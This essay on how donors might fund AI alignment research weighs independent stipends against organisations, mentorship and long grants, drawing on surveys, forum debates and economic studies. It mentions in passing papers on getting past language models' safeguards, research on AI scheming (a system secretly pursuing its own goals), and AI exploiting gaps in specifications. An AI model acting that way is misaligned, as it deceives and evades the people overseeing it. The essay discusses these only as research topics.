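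AE Studio's researchers are employees with managers, so a funder who wants unfamiliar work doesn't have to pay people to work alone. The programme's funding has also changed. In 2025 the company called its alignment work "self-funded and independent", while its current site describes the team as independent and grant-funded and advertises for government contracts, though 80,000 Hours' *AE Studio* page says commercial work still pays for the alignment research. If grants and contracts become more important, AE Studio will face more of the pressure that its profits were supposed to remove.

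The company's main evidence of neglect is its own survey of about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment or that current research covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and evaluations, which test what models can and will do. They were least enthusiastic about theory.

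AE Studio still opens its case by stating that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to work in time. But the figure comes from a 2024 survey. The company recruited almost all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, and only about 40% of them had been involved in the field for two years or more. The survey is decent evidence that many people in that community felt something was missing. It doesn't show which missing approaches are any good, and the respondents preferred the popular ones.

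A donor should take an approach's popularity seriously as a good sign if researchers looked at the evidence separately and reached the same conclusion. Few researchers may also be working on an approach because several competent ones tried it for a month and found out why it doesn't work.

In his 2024 post *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to something else. Bob picks an easier problem, produces some toy results and gets another grant. Wentworth argues that when this happens across a field, most people end up working on whatever yields results quickly, even if nobody decided it was important. A critic replied in a review that much of this is correct prioritisation, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on.

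A donor can't judge whether an idea deserves its neglect by counting researchers, because the same topics would be crowded either way. Asking people in the field why they aren't working on the idea is more useful. If they can describe what went wrong when somebody tried it, the neglect is probably deserved. If they have never thought about it, or say that it would be hard to publish, the idea may be worth funding.

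Crowding also depends on the size of the field. *Modeling and Analysis of Scholar Mobility on Scientific Landscape* (2015) describes a computer simulation in which researchers who all chose the most significant topics made the most progress when there were fewer than 150 of them. In larger populations they competed for the same topics, which slowed progress. The threshold of 150 is specific to the simulation and is weak evidence about alignment, but the pattern is plausible. Having everyone work on the most promising idea may be best for a field of a dozen people, but almost certainly not for a field of a thousand.

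Neglected research areas can also attract funding quickly. Theory was unpopular in AE Studio's survey, but Coefficient Giving has since approved $160m for Resolution, a new organisation led by Irving that does rigorous alignment research. This is its largest AI safety grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it also approved $10m towards an institute to get top mathematicians working on AI safety. Its chief executive said in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it wanted to stay willing to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics".

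Some areas listed as neglected in 2024 are now very well funded, so a donor who still follows a list from that year would be adding small grants to well-funded subjects. But much of the new money goes to teams. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions only a small budget for regranting, part of it for alignment research elsewhere. A theorist who disagrees with Resolution's approach may therefore be about as neglected as before.

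### Twenty long shots

AE Studio talks about taking "many shots on goal". Suppose a donor funds twenty projects, each with a 2% chance of a breakthrough, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one success is about 33%. If each project has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one success is about 18%.

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Twenty such projects could together be worth funding even if a sceptic who predicted that each would fail was right about nearly all of them. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) defends its programme in this way, citing $143,000 in early funding for a group that later merged with Resolution.

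But projects often depend on the same assumption. Irving contrasted two possibilities. In the first, alignment is a security problem, and a capable AI will find and exploit any gap between what people asked for and what they meant. In the second, training tolerates more error, and a system that starts out close enough to good behaviour can be helped the rest of the way. If twenty training methods all assume the second possibility, they will all fail if the first is true.

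The table keeps each project's overall chance of success at 2% and varies how much the projects depend on one shared assumption. If the assumption is false, they all fail.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each project's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 28% |
| 25% | 8% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |

The average number of successes is 0.4 in every row. In the lower rows, the successes are concentrated in a few favorable scenarios, which is wasteful if one success would have been enough. Adding more projects of the same kind doesn't help much. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 25% chance of being true, going from twenty projects to forty raises the chance of at least one success only from 20% to 24%, and adding more can't raise it above 25%.

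Spreading the projects across different assumptions works better. If the donor divides the same twenty projects into four groups of five, and each group depends on a separate assumption with a 25% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success goes back up to 30%. So a donor gets more from finding people who disagree about the nature of the problem than from finding more people. Such people are hard to find if all the applicants read the same forum and a handful of evaluators choose among them, because even unconventional projects can easily share the same assumptions.

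The 2% figure is also made up. Nobody has a list of solved alignment problems from which to work out how often strange ideas succeed, and few people can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.1% chance. If each of the twenty projects has a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 2%. An estimate of 2% for a single really odd idea may be very generous, though supporters sometimes treat a small probability as a modest assumption.

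Irving thought one new idea probably wouldn't be enough, and that several would have to fit together. If a solution needs two breakthroughs, twenty independent projects, each with a 2% chance of a breakthrough, have only about a 6% chance of producing them. But part of a solution should be easier to find than a whole one, so a donor might reasonably assume a higher chance for each project. The estimate depends heavily on whether "success" means solving alignment or contributing something other people can use, and a donor should decide which before calculating the odds.

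### Taking risks when behind

Whether a 33% chance of success is good depends on what the same money would do in ordinary research. Supporters of riskier bets expect ordinary research to fail. *Down by 30*, a LessWrong post, explains the idea with an American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left. Short, safe passes will gain some ground and make the final score look respectable, but the team will still lose. The team should throw long passes, even though they usually fail, because only an unlikely run of successes can win the game.

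The post was written with alignment in mind as one case where this applies. Some people want donors to think the same way about AI safety projects in general. They ask whether the world would be radically better if yet another set of model evaluations succeeded, compared with a project such as increasing human intelligence. Increasing human intelligence is much less likely to work, but success might change the outcome.

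The usual objection is that a strange project can do harm, by discrediting AI safety or by provoking a race to build advanced AI. Supporters answer that if the default outcome is human extinction, a failed strange project leaves the world little worse off than a failed ordinary one.

This answer depends heavily on how likely disaster is. Let *p* be the chance of disaster without the project, *a* the chance that the project prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen, and *b* the chance that it causes one that otherwise wouldn't. The project then reduces the risk by

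*p* · *a* − (1 − *p*) · *b*

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1%.

| Chance of disaster without the project | Effect of the project on the risk | How likely help must be, compared with harm, to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Falls by 0.8 percentage points | One ninth as likely |
| 50% | No change | Equally likely |
| 25% | Rises by 0.5 points | Three times as likely |
| 5% | Rises by 0.9 points | Nineteen times as likely |

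The same project is a good idea to someone who puts the risk from AI at 90% and a terrible one to someone who puts it at 5%, and researchers' estimates differ by about this much. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%.

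It may also be easier to cause harm than to help. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrows a phrase from card games, where a losing player plans around the few cards that could still win. Commenters objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows this about AI, so a person who is sure they have found the last hope may wreck a better one they never noticed. One added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish agreed this was a legitimate concern and had already warned readers against betting everything on one clever scheme.

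Most of this applies more to political campaigns than to research grants. A mathematician who spends a year on a dead end wastes perhaps $50,000 and does little other harm. Harm is more likely from research that makes AI more capable, as AE Studio deliberately does in its search for negative alignment taxes. Ordinary research carries this risk too. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay, argues that there is no longer a widely accepted definition of alignment research under which the work is robustly good for the world.

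If a research project is harmless, the more important question is whether ordinary work would reduce the risk more for the same money. A donor who shares Garriga-Alonso's confidence should spend little on any alignment research, strange or not. But Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and is fairly optimistic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman yet. A donor who thinks ordinary methods will work until models are superhuman, but might fail after that, has a reason to fund unfamiliar work on superhuman models and no particular reason to fund unfamiliar work on other problems.

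### Ryan Kidd's grant to PIBBSS

In 2024 Ryan Kidd gave $25,000 through Manifund to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Kidd helped found MATS, a large mentored fellowship, and now runs it, so he was supporting a programme that does something his own does not. He explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*.

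Kidd thought that much of the research PIBBSS supported had a low chance of success, but that it might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected or if researchers had more time. He considered MATS's mixture of basic and applied work the better overall strategy. But since AI companies and MATS were already doing that work, he thought it made sense for PIBBSS to specialise in what they left out. He could support this neglected research as insurance against being wrong, without believing that ordinary work would probably fail.

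Kidd also wanted more people who can connect new theory with experiments and sometimes start a new line of research. He thought they needed 12 to 24 months to develop. MATS lasted only ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people to suit its mentors' interests. PIBBSS had a good record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. Large funders had moved towards applied work. Kidd admitted that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to PIBBSS. Most donors who like the idea of funding such research are probably in the same position.

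His main worry was that PIBBSS would drift towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract more funding. He told it to "embrace the weird" while keeping high academic standards. He hadn't examined how it chose its fellows. He gave only the project's minimum because he doubted his money would make much difference to an organisation with a large budget.

The people at PIBBSS partly agreed with him. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and had recently stepped down as its leader, said that after two years she hadn't been entirely happy with its research outputs. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because nobody found a way to test them. She wanted 10% to 15% of a cohort to do experimental machine learning, and would start to worry above 20%. A mentor who worked on interpretability thought including some mainstream researchers improved the programme, since theorists and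 experimenters learn from each other. When someone else asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted a Darwin or a Shannon, given its liking for quick experiments, PIBBSS said it would.

There was a good reason for the drift that worried Kidd, since ideas that are never tested can stay strange indefinitely. But a programme that keeps only testable ideas will gradually come to resemble other programmes. PIBBSS reported that its 2024 fellows engaged more with present-day AI systems and produced more publishable work than the previous year's fellows. It also promised a better balance between technical and theoretical projects in future, which suggests that its staff saw some of the same problem.

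Money was less of an obstacle than Kidd feared. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $1,686,290 to PIBBSS in April 2025, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). This was 67 times Kidd's grant, and it came from the kind of large funder he thought was losing interest. PIBBSS is now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship* invited people from neuroscience, evolutionary biology, philosophy and the humanities to spend about three months in Cape Town from November 2026. Applicants don't need a specific project in mind, but they have to pass an interview, and fellows get a mentor.

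## The case for organisations, mentors and expected results

Some people think nearly every alignment researcher needs a mentor and colleagues, which PrincInt's fellows have. They also think a donor who pays someone to work alone is usually making a mistake, even if that person is very good.

### More organisations

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) soon after starting Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. He thought Apollo's job applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He called independent research a "band-aid" that suits a small number of people for a short time.

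He argued that almost anyone with a family or an established career will refuse the risk. In his experience, women are also less willing than men to work independently, though he warned that this was anecdotal. Engineers at technology companies who worry about AI would often accept a job at a safety organisation, but not a grant that might run out within a year. A donor who offers stipends never hears from these people, and may conclude that stipends work well because the applications that do arrive are good.

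Longer and larger stipends would meet part of this objection. Hobbhahn was writing about the short grants that existed, and somebody with children might leave a job for five guaranteed years at a decent salary. But a better stipend doesn't provide colleagues. One commenter under his post had led a team in industry, then spent about a year and a half on independent alignment research, with a small LTFF grant to help with the move. Many organisations had turned them down. They were "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues", and were considering a part-time job in ordinary machine learning just to have a team. The post led to a good position. This researcher already had much of the freedom that supporters of unconditional grants want to offer, and would gladly have given up some of it to have colleagues.

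Hobbhahn guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure covers people who could contribute within a month of starting. The upper figure covers those who could contribute within six months with decent mentorship, though the field doesn't seem to have enough mentors to provide it. He based the estimate on hiring rounds and conversations, and said he had no solid method.

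MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and reported that the main bottleneck was a shortage of senior people who could supervise juniors. Even organisations with money can't expand quickly, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few newcomers. They therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, and rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. A commenter asked Hobbhahn why salaries were so high if so many good people were available. The answer is probably that organisations were bidding for the few who could already work unsupervised.

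A new organisation adds little if it takes its senior staff from an old one. Hobbhahn answered that people learn to mentor by doing it, and that many fairly junior researchers would be decent mentors if they had someone to teach. He also thought the big AI companies employed many capable mentors who had little reason to take on newcomers. His answer is plausible over five or ten years, but it helps much less for someone who joins a new organisation next month and needs to know whether their idea is any good.

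The Transformative AI Fund argues that organisations are scarce. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what donors intend to give, and expects the field to run short of places to put its share. It says it can't create founders, but thinks more people would try to start organisations if the first $25,000 came quickly and reliably, since most of them now weigh months of fundraising against a safe job. The estimate covers giving to all causes, and EA Funds, which was raising money for this purpose, offers no figures on how many extra founders quicker money would produce.

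Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a "starter package" for up to five people, at $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, including the office and computing. Five people would cost $500,000 to $1.5m, so the new fund's $1m of seed money would pay for two such groups at most. But the low end of the cost per person is below the $120,000 a year Christiano paid in 2017. Hobbhahn asked only for a "somewhat reasonable plan". The group could begin by copying other people's research, develop its own agenda later and disband if things went badly. This is very close to an unrestricted grant for a group instead of one person.

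Ajeya Cotra, who then ran technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that the funder set a higher bar for funding somebody to start an organisation than for funding the same person's PhD or career change. She was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and had little time to think about new organisations. Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if an organisation failed, because its staff could work elsewhere. But Open Philanthropy had found that the new organisations it funded often brought complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced.

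Nearly all of this rests on impressions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gathered everything its author could find that April, but often the only sources were outdated or unreliable. It still concluded that the field probably needs more leaders. MATS Research describes its report as a synthesis of interview impressions, and had not formally checked how well its previous one had held up. A commenter under *AI safety is maturing* complained that the field's hiring surveys cover only insiders, when established industries might already have solved the same problem. The shortage of supervisors is probably the most reliable finding, since it comes from the people who do the hiring.

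### What a mentor adds

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan explain what researchers miss when they work alone. The views are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI. They concern "research leads", people who can come up with a new research agenda and judge whether it is good. Supporters of unconditional grants hope to find roughly the same people.

Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor may see at once that it is a dead end. At that rate, a researcher working alone would test about ten ideas in five years, while one who met a supervisor every week could also get an opinion on 250. Gleave thinks that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough.

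Working without a mentor does much more harm where researchers get little feedback from experiments than where experiments are quick. This is a reason against leaving theorists alone, because without a mentor they may have no way of discovering their mistakes. But a mentor's quick judgement is also least reliable in these areas, because it comes from having watched similar ideas succeed or fail, and nobody has yet seen an approach to aligning superhuman AI succeed. Gleave partly allows for this. He wants students to learn to predict how several good researchers would judge an idea, and expects them eventually to disagree with their own supervisor.

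*Talent needs in technical AI safety* (2024), by Ryan Kidd and colleagues at MATS, reports on 31 interviews with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. It calls people who produce new research directions "Connectors". Interviewees repeatedly said that to mature, Connectors need a network of people they regularly argue with, as well as study and experiments. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Connectors may therefore have the greatest need for colleagues, even though they are the people donors would most like to leave alone.

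Independent researchers don't necessarily need a boss. A shared office or a group of peers can give them people to argue with. A commenter under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* said the camp, which is part of the training pipeline for new researchers, was trying to work without established mentors because they were so scarce. The commenter also said MATS could not have replaced the camp in their own case. A donor could pay for a desk in a shared office and an hour of supervision every fortnight without asking for a research plan.

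### Whether a PhD already provides free funding

The 2024 MATS report also started a long argument about exploratory research. Funders told the interviewers that they saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established directions rather than "a profusion of speculative new agendas". Most organisations wanted people who could run experiments quickly, and few were looking for Connectors.

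A commenter, Tsvi, objected that the report confused what funders and employers wanted with what alignment needed. If the people in the field don't know how to solve the problem, their job advertisements are a poor guide to who might solve it. Tsvi wanted funding so that a bright young person could think about alignment from scratch for three years, starting with one year's salary and a review before renewal. Few such people were applying, but Tsvi thought this proved little because nobody encouraged them or offered them money.

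Kidd replied that the report described the job market and did not defend it. He and his colleagues changed its title to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. He also said Tsvi's proposal sounded a lot like an exploratory PhD. He quoted Gleave, who wrote that students in such a PhD have nearly guaranteed funding for three to five years and, with a hands-off supervisor, enough freedom to try two or more ambitious agendas. Kidd offered to consider funding such PhDs from his Manifund regranting budget.

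Tsvi thought this would work only for students who didn't care what anyone around them thought, including their supervisor and funder. Gleave had listed supervisors' desire for their students to publish well-recognised papers as an advantage, because a student's success reflects well on the supervisor. Tsvi saw that incentive as the problem. A student who spends three years asking whether everyone has misunderstood alignment may have nothing that a machine-learning conference would accept.

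Another commenter asked what a PhD added beyond respectability. They could see the point of one in mathematics, say, if the student had experts nearby and no pressure to publish, but expected this to be rare. They guessed that good answers to perhaps five or ten of the 213 open problems on an academic list would bring meaningful progress on the core of alignment. Gleave partly agrees. He thinks a PhD is excellent training in getting research to work but does very little to teach students to judge whether the result matters for safety. He also says that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental projects.

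Even with much more money to give away, Kidd also wasn't sure he would offer the original proposal's "no questions asked" stipends of one to three years to people who lacked mentors, useful feedback, other support or, where they needed it, access to the most advanced AI models. He was not asking for milestones, and he later funded speculative research through an organisation, as he explained in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. The support researchers need depends on their work. Somebody studying deception in language models may be stuck without access to the best ones, while a theorist can do without that access but will probably struggle without a mentor.

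Neither side had data on what happens to exploratory PhD students, and both were judging from people they knew. The disagreement narrowed by the end. Kidd said he would consider funding a revival of Refine, a programme for people with new alignment agendas, and one critic offered to help design a longer version.

The job market has since moved a little towards Tsvi's position. In the late 2025 interviews, most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. But they also wanted people who could work without supervision from the start, which doesn't help a newcomer who hopes to become a Connector.

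### The Future of Life Institute's fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has funded PhD students since 2021. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, it pays tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year in America, Britain and Canada, and $10,000 for expenses such as travel and computing. The stipend totals $200,000 over five years, the same amount that the Thiel Fellowship pays over two.

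The 2024 rules required only about a page of reporting a year. Tsvi objected to the application requirements. Applicants needed a supervisor who would confirm support for their work on existential safety, and had to provide "a technical specification of the proposed research". Tsvi replied that the point was to fund research that nobody could specify yet, and that academics have an incentive to promise support they don't mean if it brings in funding.

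Tsvi was at least slightly familiar with about a dozen of the professors on FLI's list, and guessed that one and a half of them would happily support exploratory work. Another commenter would have recommended three or four, provided those professors agreed to the aims in advance, and thought about ten more were not obviously a terrible idea. These are the opinions of two critics, and the professors weren't there to reply. A student who arrives with five years of funding is also well placed to look for the right supervisor and negotiate for freedom.

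FLI's definition of eligible research is broader than the word "specification" suggests. It includes arguing that existing lists of technical problems are misguided, which is close to what Tsvi wanted people to do. The results FLI advertises are more conventional, mostly papers on language models, covering topics such as how to get past their safeguards and the limits of training them with human feedback. This is roughly what Tsvi would have predicted, but the papers come from only a few of the 17 fellows listed. Another fellow, Caspar Oesterheld, works on cooperation between AI systems, which Kidd counted among the theoretical approaches that MATS had supported. The fellowship doesn't exclude unusual work, though it may still discourage it.

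FLI also requires fellows to agree that if, within two years of finishing, they join a company that is racing to build human-level AI and isn't pushing for strong regulation, they will give half their gross pay to charity. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among these companies. The condition doesn't restrict what fellows research, but it makes some of the best-paid jobs less attractive, and researchers with their own agendas have few other jobs to choose from. A commenter under Gleave's essay complained that large funders wanted work on particular topics, small grants lasted only a year and academic posts paid badly. The commenter suggested an organisation that would hire experienced researchers and let them follow their own interests.

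FLI did not take applications in autumn 2026. It is reconsidering the programme's direction and has given no date for reopening. Even if it reopens, a five-year PhD is harder to recommend than it was in 2024. Gleave says it takes around five years to become a research lead, and that this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. Coefficient Giving now considers that timeline possible. The same objection applies to a newcomer who wants three years to think alone.

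### Small teams and large employers

Supporters of funding individuals dispute that organisations do better research. In the comments on *Consider giving money to people, not projects*, one person mentioned a common belief in the field that most people do worse work independently. Another replied that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations, such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center when each had three or four people.

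The commenter who replied admitted that many independent researchers get nowhere and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire, but considered a large part of that output harmful. In the commenter's view, researchers at an organisation who get stuck on a hard problem tend to drift into machine-learning engineering, and some end up making AI more capable. The commenter thought universities had a similar problem, with researchers leaving for capabilities work or chasing academic prestige.

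This was one person's impression. Nobody in the discussion listed the best alignment research and counted who had done it, and people would have disagreed about the list. The examples are also better evidence for small groups than for people working alone. They support Hobbhahn as much as his opponents, because they involve three or four people with a payroll and somebody to argue with, which is what he wanted to fund.

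The complaint about redirection is most convincing for the big AI companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications, which affected the projects people were willing to start. Gleave notes that company agendas often come from above, so junior staff get little practice exploring their own ideas. He says nonprofits often have set agendas too, and that their staff may be too junior to mentor anyone well.

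Unlike an individual, an organisation can find a replacement when somebody leaves. A commenter suggested that donors ask whether one person could do the work and whether that person would be easy to replace. An organisation is probably the better choice for running the same safety tests on every new model. If only one person understands a strange theory, an organisation can't do much to keep the work going without them.

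### Outside review

AI safety researchers can now get trained, funded and published without much contact with anyone outside the field. An article in Transformer argues that this lets weak ideas survive. A close-knit group of donors pays for much of the work. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205m into the area since January 2024, and is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where new members must first win the trust of existing ones. Alex Altair, an independent researcher recruiting for a new team, found it much easier to take somebody familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet.

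The article gives examples of what can go wrong. Researchers who study human language with computers complain that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. Another group has compared the study of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. It points out that most papers on scheming are written by a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed powerful AI was close.

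These are reasons to worry about someone with no proposal, supervisor or expected output. But most AI safety organisations depend on the same donors and the same circle of friends, so giving that person a job wouldn't solve the problem. Hobbhahn himself told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Conference review has also become less reliable because overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

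David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has written that AI safety researchers outside universities give several reasons for not publishing in the usual places: they are too busy, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. Researchers who believe the last reason are unlikely to find out if they are wrong. One critic of exploratory PhDs rated Krueger highest as a possible supervisor, so it is hard to dismiss him as not understanding alignment.

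Transformer's case rests on interviews and examples. It shows how errors could survive in self-published safety research, but it doesn't compare how often that research and peer-reviewed work turn out to be wrong. Donors worried about such errors can pay for outside criticism without funding an organisation or requiring a conference paper. Paying two sceptical academics $1,000 a day to each spend three days a year on a fellow's work would cost $6,000, or 6% of the $100,000 a fellow would receive each year at the Thiel rate.

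## Whether long, unconditional funding changes research

Supporters of unconditional grants expect researchers to choose bolder projects when they aren't afraid of losing their income. Too few people in alignment have had such grants for anyone to test this. Economists have looked for the effect in other sciences, mainly biomedicine, where many scientists depend on project grants of about three years, and a few have longer funding and can change their plans freely.

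### A safe project and a risky one

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, asks how to pay someone to try new methods when those methods usually fail. His model has two periods. In each, a worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method with an unknown chance, or shirk. The new method initially looks worse than the conventional one, but looks better after a single success.

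Suppose that a conventional project succeeds half the time. A new approach has a 40% chance of being right. If it is right it always works, and if it is wrong it never does. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A researcher who does conventional work for two years can expect one success. Another tries the new approach, keeps it if it works in the first year and otherwise goes back to conventional work. The expected number of successes is then

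0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1

So the new approach is worth trying, although it will probably fail in the first year. But if the funder renews only those who succeed in the first year, conventional work gives the researcher a 50% chance of keeping the salary, and the new approach gives only 40%. A researcher who needs the salary will do conventional work, and the funder will get less research than it could have had.

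The two strategies also produce different patterns of results.

| First year, then second year | Conventional work throughout | New approach first |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 40% |
| Success, failure | 25% | 0% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 30% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 30% |

In this example, anyone who succeeds and then fails must have chosen the safe approach, while someone who fails twice is slightly more likely to have tried the new one. Manso shows that a funder who wants exploration should therefore pay nothing for early success alone and reward success at the end. When the new approach is very unlikely to work, it can make sense to pay people for failing early.

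The funder also has to make this promise in advance. Manso finds that if the funder only wants more conventional work, a series of short contracts does as well as a long one. Short contracts are always worse at producing exploration, and sometimes can't produce it at all.

Longer horizons make riskier projects worthwhile. If the new approach in the example has a 20% chance of being right, trying it isn't worthwhile over two years, breaks even over four and is worthwhile over any longer period. With a 2% chance, it would take more than 49 years to be worthwhile. But Manso points out that one person's discovery can help a whole team. Over five years, the 2% approach is worth trying if more than a dozen researchers would switch to it once it worked. An alignment researcher could easily be right to try something that looks hopeless as a career plan, provided that other people would notice a success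 and use it.

None of this supports giving money with no conditions at all. In the model, people who are paid the same whatever happens may do nothing, which is why the reward at the end is so important. The exception is someone who finds neither kind of work a burden, and who therefore wants what the funder wants and needs no incentive. Supporters of unconditional fellowships are in effect betting that they can find such people. That bet may be reasonable for someone who already works on alignment in the evenings without pay.

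Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which subjects ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods (Manso, *Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of subjects whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended with the stand in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on ordinary performance pay.

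The fixed wage is the closest of the three contracts to an unconditional stipend. It did better than the contract that paid for results from the start, but worse than the one that forgave early failures and paid for results later. Christiano's 2017 offer looked similar to that last contract, since he paid living costs first and was willing to buy credit for good work afterwards. But people can find the best location for a lemonade stand in 20 tries and see sales rise when they do, while alignment researchers may get no such signal.

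### The Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), America's main public funder of biomedical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project, though he would have lost his funding if it had failed. The project worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the mice it made possible.

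Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, use this story to ask how many scientists take the reviewers' advice instead. The story also complicates the argument that project grants make research timid, since Capecchi did his prizewinning work on a project grant, though it left him to bear the risk.

One study compared NIH-funded scientists with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that says it funds "people, not projects". A typical NIH project grant lasted three years and funded experiments described in advance. Howard Hughes appointed most investigators for five years and let them change direction freely. The first review was fairly lenient, and investigators who failed a review still received two years of funding while they looked for other money.

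Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing very well, so a fair comparison was hard to make. Without a list of the runners-up, the study compared 73 investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with similar people among 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. Senior scientists had chosen both groups for their promise, but the prizes were small one-off sums, so the prize winners still needed ordinary grants.

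The authors then estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from factors including their highly cited papers, NIH funding, age, sex and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group and gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators. Their preferred method compares the change in each investigator's output after appointment with the change for these similar prize winners, which removes the effect of any constant difference in talent.

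By this method, Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, including 55% more among the most cited 5% in the life sciences and 97% more in the top 1%. Their topics changed more after appointment, and a wider range of journals cited them. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before appointment.

Azoulay and colleagues rely heavily on the flops. If Howard Hughes had simply chosen future stars, its investigators should have had more successes and fewer flops. But they also published more papers overall, about 26% more in a similar comparison without the before-and-after step, so much of the increase in flops could have come from writing more papers.

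Selection remains a serious worry. At the start, the average investigator already had 8.5 papers in the top 1%, against 3.7 for the average prize winner. Adjusting for observed differences reduced the estimated effects by about a third, and there were probably other, unmeasured differences. The investigators' output was already rising just before their appointment, and a good jury may spot someone who is about to try something new. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

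Even if the programme caused the improvement, the freedom it gave investigators may not have been the reason. They also received prestige, expert criticism and budgets described in the study as relatively lavish. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees did. A donor who offers someone freedom and $75,000 a year is offering only part of what the Howard Hughes programme provided.

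The funding also had conditions. For renewal, investigators submitted their five best papers and a short research plan, then defended their work before a panel of eminent scientists. About 15% lost their appointment at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, so nearly 40% were out by the end of two terms. Scientific output had no clear effect on who survived the first review but a strong effect on who survived the second, which is close to what Manso's theory recommends.

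For about three years after appointment, the investigators' output was no better than the comparison group's, and it pulled ahead only after four or five. If alignment researchers were equally slow, a donor who evaluated a two-year fellowship when it ended would see no benefit, even if the fellowship was working.

### Longer grants and secure jobs

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effect of a grant's length from the other features of Howard Hughes funding. They surveyed American professors and offered each one a hypothetical grant with a randomly chosen size, between $100,000 and $2m, and length, between two and ten years. The professors then chose from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

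Longer grants made professors less interested in working faster but, on average, not noticeably more willing to pursue riskier projects. But making a grant about 2.7 times as long, say from three years to eight, raised the share choosing riskier projects by roughly ten percentage points more among tenured professors than among the rest. Myers and Tham suggest that a long grant encourages risk only in people who already have a secure job, or enough reputation and resources to risk losing some.

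That should worry anyone who wants to fund independent researchers, since none of them has tenure. An untenured professor with an eight-year grant may still come up for tenure in three years, and the grant doesn't help much if they have nothing to show by then. An independent researcher has a similar problem when the money runs out.

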